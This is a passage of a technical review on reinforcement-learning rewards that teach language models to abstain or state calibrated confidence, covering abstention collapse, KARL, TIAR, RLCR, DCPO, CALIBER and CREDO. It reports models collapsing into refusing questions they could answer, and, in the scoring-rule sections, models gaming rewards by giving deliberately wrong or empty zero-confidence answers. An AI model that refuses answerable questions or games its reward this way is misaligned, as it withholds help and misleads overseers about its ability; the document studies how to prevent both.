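Under Chow's rule, a rational agent would decide each question separately, answering if its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. But a network uses the same weights to respond to every question, so an update that makes it abstain on a hard question can also make it abstain on an easy one.

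Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analysed how this can end with a model that refuses almost everything. Suppose the model answers a question with probability *P*, and let *v* be the log-odds of answering. A small increase in *v* changes the expected reward at the rate

$$P(1-P)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)\,p-\lambda\bigr]$$

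The bracket is positive for questions where the model's accuracy is above the threshold and negative for those where it is below. If the model's average accuracy is below the threshold, answering every question loses reward on average. Training can then increase reward fastest by lowering the model's general tendency to answer, which affects all questions, so *P* falls on the easy ones too.

The factor *P*(1 − *P*) approaches zero as *P* does. It is 0.25 at *P* = 50% and 0.0001 at *P* = 0.01%. The easy questions still push the model towards answering, but the push is 2,500 times weaker at the lower *P*, because the model hardly ever samples an answer that could earn the reward.

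One might expect the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to pull the model back. For the choice between answering and abstaining, the strength of that pull is

$$\beta\,P(1-P)\,(v_0 - v)$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value of *v* and β is the weight of the penalty. It contains the same factor. If the model began by answering 88% of the time and now answers 0.01% of the time, the distance $v_0 - v$ has grown to about 11, but the pull is only about 0.001β. The reward's push towards answering and the pull back to the starting model therefore vanish together.

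The total penalty for refusing everything is also small. For a model that initially answered 88% of questions, it is 2.1β per question, or 0.02 when β is 0.01. Suppose λ is 3 and 70% of the model's answers are right. Answering 88% of the questions then gives an average reward of −0.18, so refusing them all raises the reward by 0.18 and incurs a penalty of 0.02. Answering selectively would give a higher reward than either, but the model's tendency to answer, which is shared across questions, can collapse before it learns to be selective.

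None of this shows in the average reward, which rises from −0.18 towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

### How GRPO can replace the chosen penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem once answers are rare. Suppose a group has seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's reward is −λ, the mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33λ. λ cancels out, so the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 however large λ is. If the single answer is right, its advantage is +2.65.

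Right and wrong answers now count equally, as if the developer had set the penalty to 1 and the threshold to 50%. If the developer actually chose a penalty of 9, the model should abstain on a question it gets right 60% of the time, since answering has an expected reward of −3. But in these groups GRPO pushes the model towards answering.

When answers are more common, the chosen penalty matters again and works in the opposite direction. Che and colleagues show that on questions between the two thresholds, the model can settle at about one answer per group. The group size, which developers usually choose for other reasons, then determines how often the model abstains.

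Leaving out the division keeps the chosen penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which all responses have the same reward, a common way to speed up GRPO, doesn't prevent it either. Discarding them changes how many responses each training step needs, but not the average gradient per sampled response.

### How far the collapse analysis applies

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They built the training mix so that answering everything would lose reward. They updated all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's parameters with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and ran the experiment three times. The model's first token had to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "refuse".

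On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they repeated the runs without the reward signal from questions the model usually got wrong, the median stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that the signal from those hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

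A single run of the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000 steps, which is longer than most developers would wait.

The result depends on three conditions:

- answering every question in the training mix would lose reward on average
- the questions share a limited signal that determines whether the model answers
- the model chooses during training whether to abstain

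In the analysis, the collapse does not occur if any one of them is missing. The proof covers only simplified models, not general transformers. The experiments extend the result to a real network, but only for one model family and a forced choice at the first token. Ordinary written refusals, which a model may reach after some reasoning, remain untested.

Che and colleagues give two reasons why TruthRL did not collapse. Its penalty of 1 is the value that GRPO would substitute anyway, and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. They recommend instead that the model always answer and state its confidence, and that software withhold the doubtful answers.

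### Average accuracy as a warning

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how well a developer can predict the collapse before training. They compare what a model earns for certain with what it earns on average by trying. Adding λ to every reward doesn't change the incentives, and it makes the comparison simple: an abstention earns λ, a right answer 1 + λ and a wrong answer nothing. Trying pays more as long as the model's average accuracy *p* satisfies *p*(1 + λ) > λ, so the critical penalty is

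$$\lambda^* = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is Chow's rule, which determines whether the model should answer a single question, applied to the average accuracy of the whole training set. Used this way, it helps predict whether the model will continue to answer at all.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using GRPO without the division. The model's initial accuracy when it answered was 0.701, so the critical penalty was 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. Before training, it abstained on 2% of 500 held-out problems. The table shows how often it abstained on them after 100 steps.

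| Penalty | Relative to the critical value | Threshold | Abstained | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | one quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% | 2 |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% | 1 |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 75% | 6% | 1 |
| 9.38 | 4 times | 90% | at least 99% | 2 |

At the highest penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. A rational agent with a 90% threshold would have answered them.

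The model kept answering in the run at 1.25 times the critical value because it improved quickly enough. Answering was worthwhile only if accuracy exceeded 75%, and the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed that level within 40 steps. With a penalty of 9.38, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the model improving and its attempts disappearing.

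Accuracy also rose from 0.71 to 0.79 in a run with the lowest penalty, where the model skipped almost nothing. A model can raise its accuracy on the problems it answers by skipping hard ones, but that explains little of the gain in this run.

The results from Jha and colleagues also fit this comparison. When allowed to abstain, the untrained Granite got about 48% of its answers right and Qwen about 71%. Granite abstained on most questions when the threshold reached 50% and on all of them at 65%. Qwen, whose accuracy was above every threshold tested, continued to answer most questions.

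For abstention, though, the evidence comes from six runs of one small model. The breakdown occurs somewhere between penalties of 2.93 and 9.38, a wide range. The runs also give little evidence that the model learns which problems to skip. At a penalty of 1.88, it still answered most of the problems on which its accuracy before training was below the threshold.

### Starting with a low penalty

The race suggests that a developer should let the model improve before penalizing errors heavily. Bottman and Oblomkov call this schedule "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with rewards under which trying to answer clearly earns more on average than saying "I don't know", then measures the success rate again, and switches to the intended rewards once trying would earn more under those too.

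The experiment tested the schedule on logic problems in Datalog, a simple rule language, and not on abstention. The model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. It always received a fixed reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. It received a larger reward for "underivable", but only if it also correctly listed everything that could be derived. On an underivable problem, the false answer "derivable" was therefore the safe choice, as "I don't know" is on a mathematics problem.

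In three runs that used the intended rewards from the start, the share of honest verdicts on underivable problems fell to between 4% and 15%, then rose to between 20% and 47% by the end. In the other three runs, the researchers first trained the model for 200 steps with a reward only for valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. After the switch to the intended rewards, the share of honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%.

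To confirm that improvement made the difference in such races, they also ran versions that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model could not increase it by improving. In nine matched pairs below the critical point, all the random versions collapsed, while five of the ordinary ones survived and two were undecided.

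The equivalent for abstention would be to raise the penalty in stages. A model that starts at 70% accuracy could train with a penalty of 1 and move to 3 once its accuracy on the questions it answers is above 75%. But it might stop abstaining altogether in the first stage, which would leave no abstentions for the higher penalty to reinforce.

### KARL and TIAR: rewards that depend on what the model knows

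Two methods use the sampled group to estimate whether the model can answer a question, and change the incentive to abstain accordingly.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives right answers +1 and wrong answers −1. Abstentions get +1 if no answer in the group is right, and −1 otherwise.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and calculate the advantages with GRPO. They then add 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempts in the group that were right. Giving abstentions a reward of 1 − 2*p̂* instead would change the mean and standard deviation for the whole group. In the group with one right answer, that answer's advantage would drop from +2.12 to +1.54, which would weaken the training signal from a rare success.

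The table shows the advantage of an abstention in three groups of eight, each with two abstentions.

| Reward | 0 right, 6 wrong | 1 right, 5 wrong | 4 right, 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| +1, 0, −1 | +1.73 | +0.71 | −0.30 |
| KARL | +1.73 | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| TIAR | +2.73 | +1.37 | −0.63 |

KARL treats a question as answerable if the model gets it right even once. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly has a 57% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts, and KARL would then penalise it for abstaining. TIAR leaves the threshold at 50% and strengthens the incentives to answer above it and abstain below it.

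Gao and colleagues designed KARL to escape the "abstention trap". When they trained models with the fixed reward of +1, 0 and −1, abstentions rose quickly and accuracy fell. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on everything. They trace this to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, where abstaining always earns the higher reward. Such groups are especially common early in training. So a fixed reward with a penalty of 1 is not always safe, although TruthRL's published models did not collapse.

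KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use an ordinary binary reward, under which groups without a right answer have no effect on training, and the other half use KARL's reward. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. The same could happen to a model whose developer starts with too low a penalty.

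The table shows their results on Natural Questions, the source of the training questions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% / 55% / 6% | 23% / 45% / 33% |
| Binary reward | 56% / 44% / 0% | 37% / 63% / 0% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 35% / 12% / 54% | 12% / 5% / 83% |
| KARL | 43% / 17% / 41% | 26% / 24% / 50% |

With KARL, Llama gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than with the fixed reward. That makes KARL better for Llama if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, KARL added 14.4 right answers and 19.1 wrong ones, which lowers that threshold to 0.75. The paper's claim of a better trade-off relies on a combined score that gives errors less weight than would suit many applications. KARL's advantage was clearer on biomedical questions,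 which were not part of the training and where Llama gave 18.7 more right answers and 5.5 more wrong ones.

The evidence for TIAR is weaker. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions for 20 steps, with one run per method, and tested on AbstentionBench. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost the same. TIAR also strengthens the push towards abstaining in groups without a right answer, which Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. A longer run would show whether this matters.

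KARL is therefore worth trying when a fixed reward makes the model too cautious and errors do fairly little harm. It is less suitable when errors are harmful, because it encourages the model to answer after one lucky success.

### Choosing and monitoring the penalty

1. **Measure the starting model.** Give it the option to abstain and sample each training question at least eight times. Record its accuracy when it answers and how often it abstains. If it almost never abstains, train it first on a small number of demonstrations that attach "I don't know" to questions it consistently fails.

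2. **Choose the penalty from the harm, then compare it with *p*/(1 − *p*).** A model with 80% accuracy has a critical penalty of 4, so a penalty of 3 leaves some margin and one of 9 invites collapse. If the intended penalty is too high, start lower and raise it as accuracy improves. Adding questions that the model can answer also helps, since it raises the average accuracy of the training mix.

3. **Leave out the division by the standard deviation,** so that the penalty retains its intended size when answers become rare.

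4. **Set aside two groups of questions before training:** some that the model answered correctly in every sample, and some that it never answered correctly. Track coverage, the share of questions it answers, separately for each group. Check it every few steps at the start, because a model can go silent within ten.

In a successful run, coverage stays high on the questions the model can solve and falls on the rest. If coverage doesn't change on either group, the penalty is too low or the model isn't sampling enough abstentions to learn from. If coverage falls on both, the developer should stop the run, even if the average reward is still rising, go back to a copy of the model saved before coverage fell, and resume training with a lower penalty.

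## Training a model to state how confident it is

An abstention reward teaches a model to answer only when its confidence is above a single cutoff. If the cutoff is 75%, users can't tell an answer the model is 76% sure of from one it is 99% sure of. Developers can avoid fixing a cutoff by having the model always answer and state the probability that its answer is right. Each user or program can then decide which answers to trust. This requires a reward that scores the stated probability as well as the answer.

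### RLCR: correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$r = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence and −0.01 with 10%.

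If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the model states its real chance of being right, so stating that chance gives the highest expected reward for any given answer. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The table shows some of the model's choices when that answer has a 70% chance of being right.

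| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Gives the 70% answer and states 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Gives the 70% answer and states 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Gives the 70% answer and states 1 | 0.40 |
| Gives a 20% answer and states 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0 | 0 |

By contrast, PPO-C's bonus favours the extremes.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without its division by the standard deviation. One run used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions. The other used 15,000 mathematics problems from the large Big-Math collection. The table compares results on questions like those used in training with averages over five or six other sets, which cover trivia, science,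 common sense and (for the HotpotQA models) mathematics.

| Training | Familiar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
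| Mathematics: binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On familiar questions, RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also raised AUROC, so the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones and wasn't just lower overall. On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model was much better calibrated than the model trained with the binary reward, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by more than 20 points on average.

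The comparison favours RLCR somewhat, because the binary-reward model had not been trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline used a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the binary-reward model's answers were right. After HotpotQA training, its ECE was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, slightly worse than RLCR. On familiar mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78). However, this method requires the developer to train and run two large models.

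Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When told to skip the analysis, the RLCR model gave responses less than half as long, and its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. The binary-reward model still had an ECE of 0.34 when asked to write the analysis.

The size of the benefit depends on the starting model. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of $2q - q^2$ for right answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones, which is equivalent to RLCR's. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper compared the trained model with the original one, so the result supports the calibration claim but doesn't show how accurate the model would have been if trained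 with a binary reward.

### How a model can exploit a proper scoring rule

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the best expected score for a given answer by stating its actual confidence. But the model can still choose an answer whose outcome is easy to predict, and the easiest is one that is certainly wrong. The table compares an honest attempt with a deliberate error at zero confidence. "Log loss" here means adding the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome.

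| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Honest attempt, 70% chance | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log loss | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0 |

Under the Brier score alone, the deliberate error is always at least as good as an honest attempt. Adding a correctness reward to log loss isn't enough to prevent deliberate errors, because log loss has no upper limit. If the model states 10%, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30 and a wrong one earns ln 0.9 = −0.11, so the model scores lower for being right. Under RLCR, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one with the same stated confidence $q$, so being right never lowers the reward.

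Bereket and Leskovec could safely use log loss alone because their model predicted laboratory results, which it could not change. This reason doesn't apply to a model that answers questions, because it chooses the answer as well as the confidence.

Damani and colleagues observed the exploit in practice. When they took a model that had been trained with a binary reward and continued training it with the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its ECE and Brier score were perfect. A reward of correctness plus log loss produced the same collapse in a guessing game with five options. On HotpotQA, however, that reward gave 59.5% accuracy and no sign of deliberate errors. Damani and colleagues suggest that the exploit depends on the data and the size of the model.

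### Which rewards are safe?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards leave no incentive for deliberate errors. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, their conditions amount to

$$f'(q) = (1-q)\,w(q), \qquad g'(q) = -q\,w(q), \qquad w(q) \ge 0, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

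The first two conditions give the amount the model gains or loses by stating slightly more confidence. If it states confidence $q$ and its real chance of being right is $p$, the expected change is $w(q)(p-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is below $p$ and negative when $q$ is above it. The last condition requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. If $w$ is zero everywhere, as under the binary reward, the model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but it also has no incentive to state its confidence honestly. A useful reward therefore needs $w$ above zero.

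RLCR has $w = 2$ and $f(0) = g(0) = 0$, so it passes. Doubling its Brier penalty makes $f(0) = -1$, and a deliberately wrong answer then earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With a reward of correctness plus log loss, the same happens below about 65%.

These rewards are closely related to abstention penalties. Tan and colleagues show that, apart from constants added to $f$ and $g$, every safe reward is a weighted mixture of tests with different abstention thresholds. A model that states 70% counts as having answered in every test with a threshold below 70% and as having abstained in the rest. RLCR gives threshold $t$ the weight $2(1-t)$.

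They then trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on the easier math problems in DeepMath-103K.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | HotpotQA: medium | HotpotQA: hard | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0% |
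| Correctness plus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions but only about a sixth on easy ones. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it was selecting which questions to get wrong. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with zero confidence, which looks honest, but the model could have answered many of these questions.

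The exploit hardly appeared on the ordinary version of HotpotQA, where the model was right about 66% of the time, or on Big-Math, where it solved most of the easy and medium problems. Low average accuracy, which causes the collapse into abstention, may therefore cause the exploit too, but Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions to future work. A developer can detect the exploit by tracking accuracy separately for questions of different difficulty, but not by tracking ECE.

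Log loss is usable if the developer scales it down. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only on correctness. Limiting stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5% would remove the remaining incentive for deliberate errors.

### Rewards that lean towards caution

Safe rewards also differ in how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalizes both equally. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. Another safe reward gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. This reward penalizes overconfidence more, so in the same example, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047.

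Tan and colleagues arranged eight rewards from the one they expected to produce the most overconfidence to the one they expected to produce the least:

1. correctness only
2. three rewards that penalise underconfidence more than overconfidence
3. RLCR's reward
4. two rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence
5. the reward with $q + \ln(1-q)$

The trained models mostly followed this order across three small models and several datasets. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to follow the answer format.

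A cautious reward makes sense when people will act on high-confidence answers without checking them. But accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1% with the last reward on the list, compared with 51.1% with RLCR's reward. Although the conditions guarantee that the model has no incentive to answer badly, it may not learn equally well from every reward.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

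Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull a model in opposite directions, which would explain why methods such as RLCR lose accuracy. They consider the model's average confidence over all the responses it might give to a question, and they make two assumptions:

- the model is overconfident on the question, so its average confidence is higher than its accuracy
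- its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones

Under the second assumption, making right responses more probable also raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model means lowering its average confidence, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration (the directions in which each goal would change the model's weights) conflict.

The proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although training changes it. Suppose half of a model's responses are right with 95% confidence and half are wrong with 85%. If training raises the share of right responses to 60%, average confidence rises from 90% to 91%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 31. RLCR also scores each response separately instead of using average confidence. In this example, the Brier penalty is 0.0025 for a right response and 0.72 for a wrong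 one, so the calibration term favours right responses too. The case for a conflict therefore depends on the experiments.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards different parts of a response differently. The reasoning and the answer get the ordinary binary reward. The tokens that state the confidence get a penalty equal to the distance between that confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the fraction of responses in its group that are right. If two of eight responses are right, the target is 0.625 for each right response and 0.125 for each wrong one.

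Group accuracy makes the target less noisy but also pulls it towards the middle. A model that could tell perfectly which of these responses were right should state 100% for the right ones and 0% for the wrong ones, but DCPO would teach it to state 62.5% and 12.5%. Tan and colleagues also point out that the penalty isn't a proper scoring rule.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR and averaged the results over five mathematics tests. The expected calibration error of the model's stated confidence was 0.435 before this training, 0.372 after GRPO with a binary reward, 0.139 after RLCR and 0.128 after DCPO. DCPO's calibration was only slightly better than RLCR's, and the two methods differed mainly in accuracy.

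| Test | GRPO, not asked for confidence | GRPO, asked for confidence | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| AMC23 and AMC24 | 70% | 65% | 68% | 72% |
| AIME24 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| AIME25 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Average of five tests | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |

Simply asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3 points. When both models were asked, RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on MATH-500 and the AMC tests and less accurate only on the two AIME tests, which are the hardest. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so a drop of 7 points is about two problems. The loss for Llama 3.1 8B is less likely to be chance because it was measured on the 500 problems in MATH-500, where the model solved 36.3% after GRPO, 28.8% after RLCR and 36.5% after DCPO. The losses were thus largest on problems that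 the model usually gets wrong.

RLCR's reward offers a possible explanation. At a stated confidence of 10%, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under the binary reward. The model therefore has little incentive to solve a problem when its stated confidence is low. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore much of this incentive, but it also pushes stated probabilities to the extremes. Ma and colleagues saw extreme values in their RLCR model, while Damani and colleagues, who left the division out, report that their model used the full range of confidence. Differences in how the two groups ran GRPO may explain part of the dispute.

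When Ma and colleagues removed the separate training from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This is the best evidence for their approach. However, an experiment by Damani and colleagues suggests that separation can make a model's confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They took a model already trained with the binary reward and applied a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was 62.0%, the same as RLCR's, but its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR.

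Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, compared RLCR with a binary reward under identical conditions. RLCR's accuracy on familiar mathematics was 0.3 points lower for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.7 points lower for a 30-billion one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions unlike the training problems, the smaller model lost nothing, but the larger one scored 42.8% with RLCR and 59.9% with the binary reward. (Their version of DCPO left out the separate training, so it doesn't test Ma and colleagues' main idea.)

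The claim that RLCR doesn't reduce accuracy therefore holds fairly well for familiar questions that the model can often answer. It doesn't hold reliably for very hard problems or unfamiliar tasks, so a developer should measure accuracy on both before choosing RLCR.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of success before it starts reasoning, when it has seen only the question, or afterwards, when it can also judge its own solution. Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains the model to give both estimates. The target for the first is the accuracy of the whole group of sampled responses, and the target for the second is whether this particular response was right. If two of eight responses are right, the first target is 0.25 for all eight, and the second is 1 for the two right responses and 0 for the other six.

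The table shows the ECE of the second estimate. All the models trained on Big-Math, so the last three columns are unfamiliar tasks.

| Model and method | Big-Math | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

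CALIBER was better calibrated than RLCR in every column, though only slightly for the larger model on familiar problems. Its accuracy on Big-Math was about 1 to 2 points below that of the binary reward. The researchers used the same Big-Math questions to choose which saved copy of each model to report, so the Big-Math figures may slightly overstate performance. The results on the other tasks don't have this problem.

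One experiment swapped the targets to test whether their matching mattered. On Big-Math, the swapped version of the 7-billion-parameter model was about as well calibrated as the original, but on unfamiliar tasks the swap raised ECE for both models. On TriviaQA, for example, the larger model's ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256.

The second estimate was close to the first. On unfamiliar tasks, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. The first estimate could still be useful by itself, for instance to decide whether to send a question to a stronger model before spending computation on it.

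CALIBER needs a warm-up phase that trains only the first estimate. All the responses in a group share the same first target, so if the model states nearly the same first estimate in each, the rewards barely differ and GRPO gets little training signal. Without the warm-up, the first estimates soon narrowed to a handful of values and stayed there. Finlay and colleagues ran the warm-up for 400 of the 500 steps with the smaller model and for 100 steps with the larger one.

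Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write the word "uncertain" as a marker partway through its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. A marker gives less information than a probability, but software can respond to it by looking up a fact before the model answers. Over six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of this gain probably came from format, because the original model finished only 59% of its responses with an answer and the trained one finished nearly all of them.

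### Reading confidence from two tokens

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues that having a model write its confidence as a number adds error. If a model's real chance of being right is 0.7, but it writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, its average Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always wrote 0.7. Sampling the number also limits how the model learns, because the reward shows how good the sampled number was but not how each weight should change to improve it.

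The paper's method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer, the software reads the probabilities of both tokens and calculates

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and is a smooth function of the model's weights, so the training software can compute the gradient of its squared error directly, as it does for cross-entropy, instead of relying on a reward. As in DCPO, the target mixes a response's own correctness with its group's accuracy, so it also pulls the confidence towards the middle.

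CREDO also uses the model's stated confidence to improve accuracy. When training the model to answer, it gives more weight to responses with surprising outcomes, such as confident errors or unexpected successes. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and programming than with the other methods it tested.

The method requires token probabilities, which many developers who use another company's model can't access. The model doesn't write its confidence in its answer, so users see it only if the software displays it.

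### When a model states only a few values

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that the released models Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Their stated confidence bunched at a few high values even when their answers were wrong.

During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly shifted between a few common confidence values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This may be why RLCR helped Qwen3-8B less than the other models in Damani and colleagues' experiments.

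The cause resembles that of the collapse into abstention. In a simplified model of how a language model chooses between confidence values, the push towards a value is weaker when the model rarely states that value. Suppose the real chance that an answer is correct is 30%, and the model states either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% half the time, the push towards 30% is 0.106. If it states 30% only 1% of the time, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, even though 30% is the correct value.

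Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a short stage of demonstration training before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question from the model itself.
2. Replace the confidence in each response with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness.
3. Select an equal number of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets are otherwise exactly 0 or 1.
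4. Train the model on the confidence in all the selected responses, but on the reasoning and answer only in the correct ones.

The last step trains the model to state low confidence on wrong answers without training it to imitate those answers. Because the model generated the responses, they are also less likely to contain facts it hasn't already learned.

Wang and colleagues report that starting with CalibSFT improved calibration and AUROC across 16 tests and five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed about the same.

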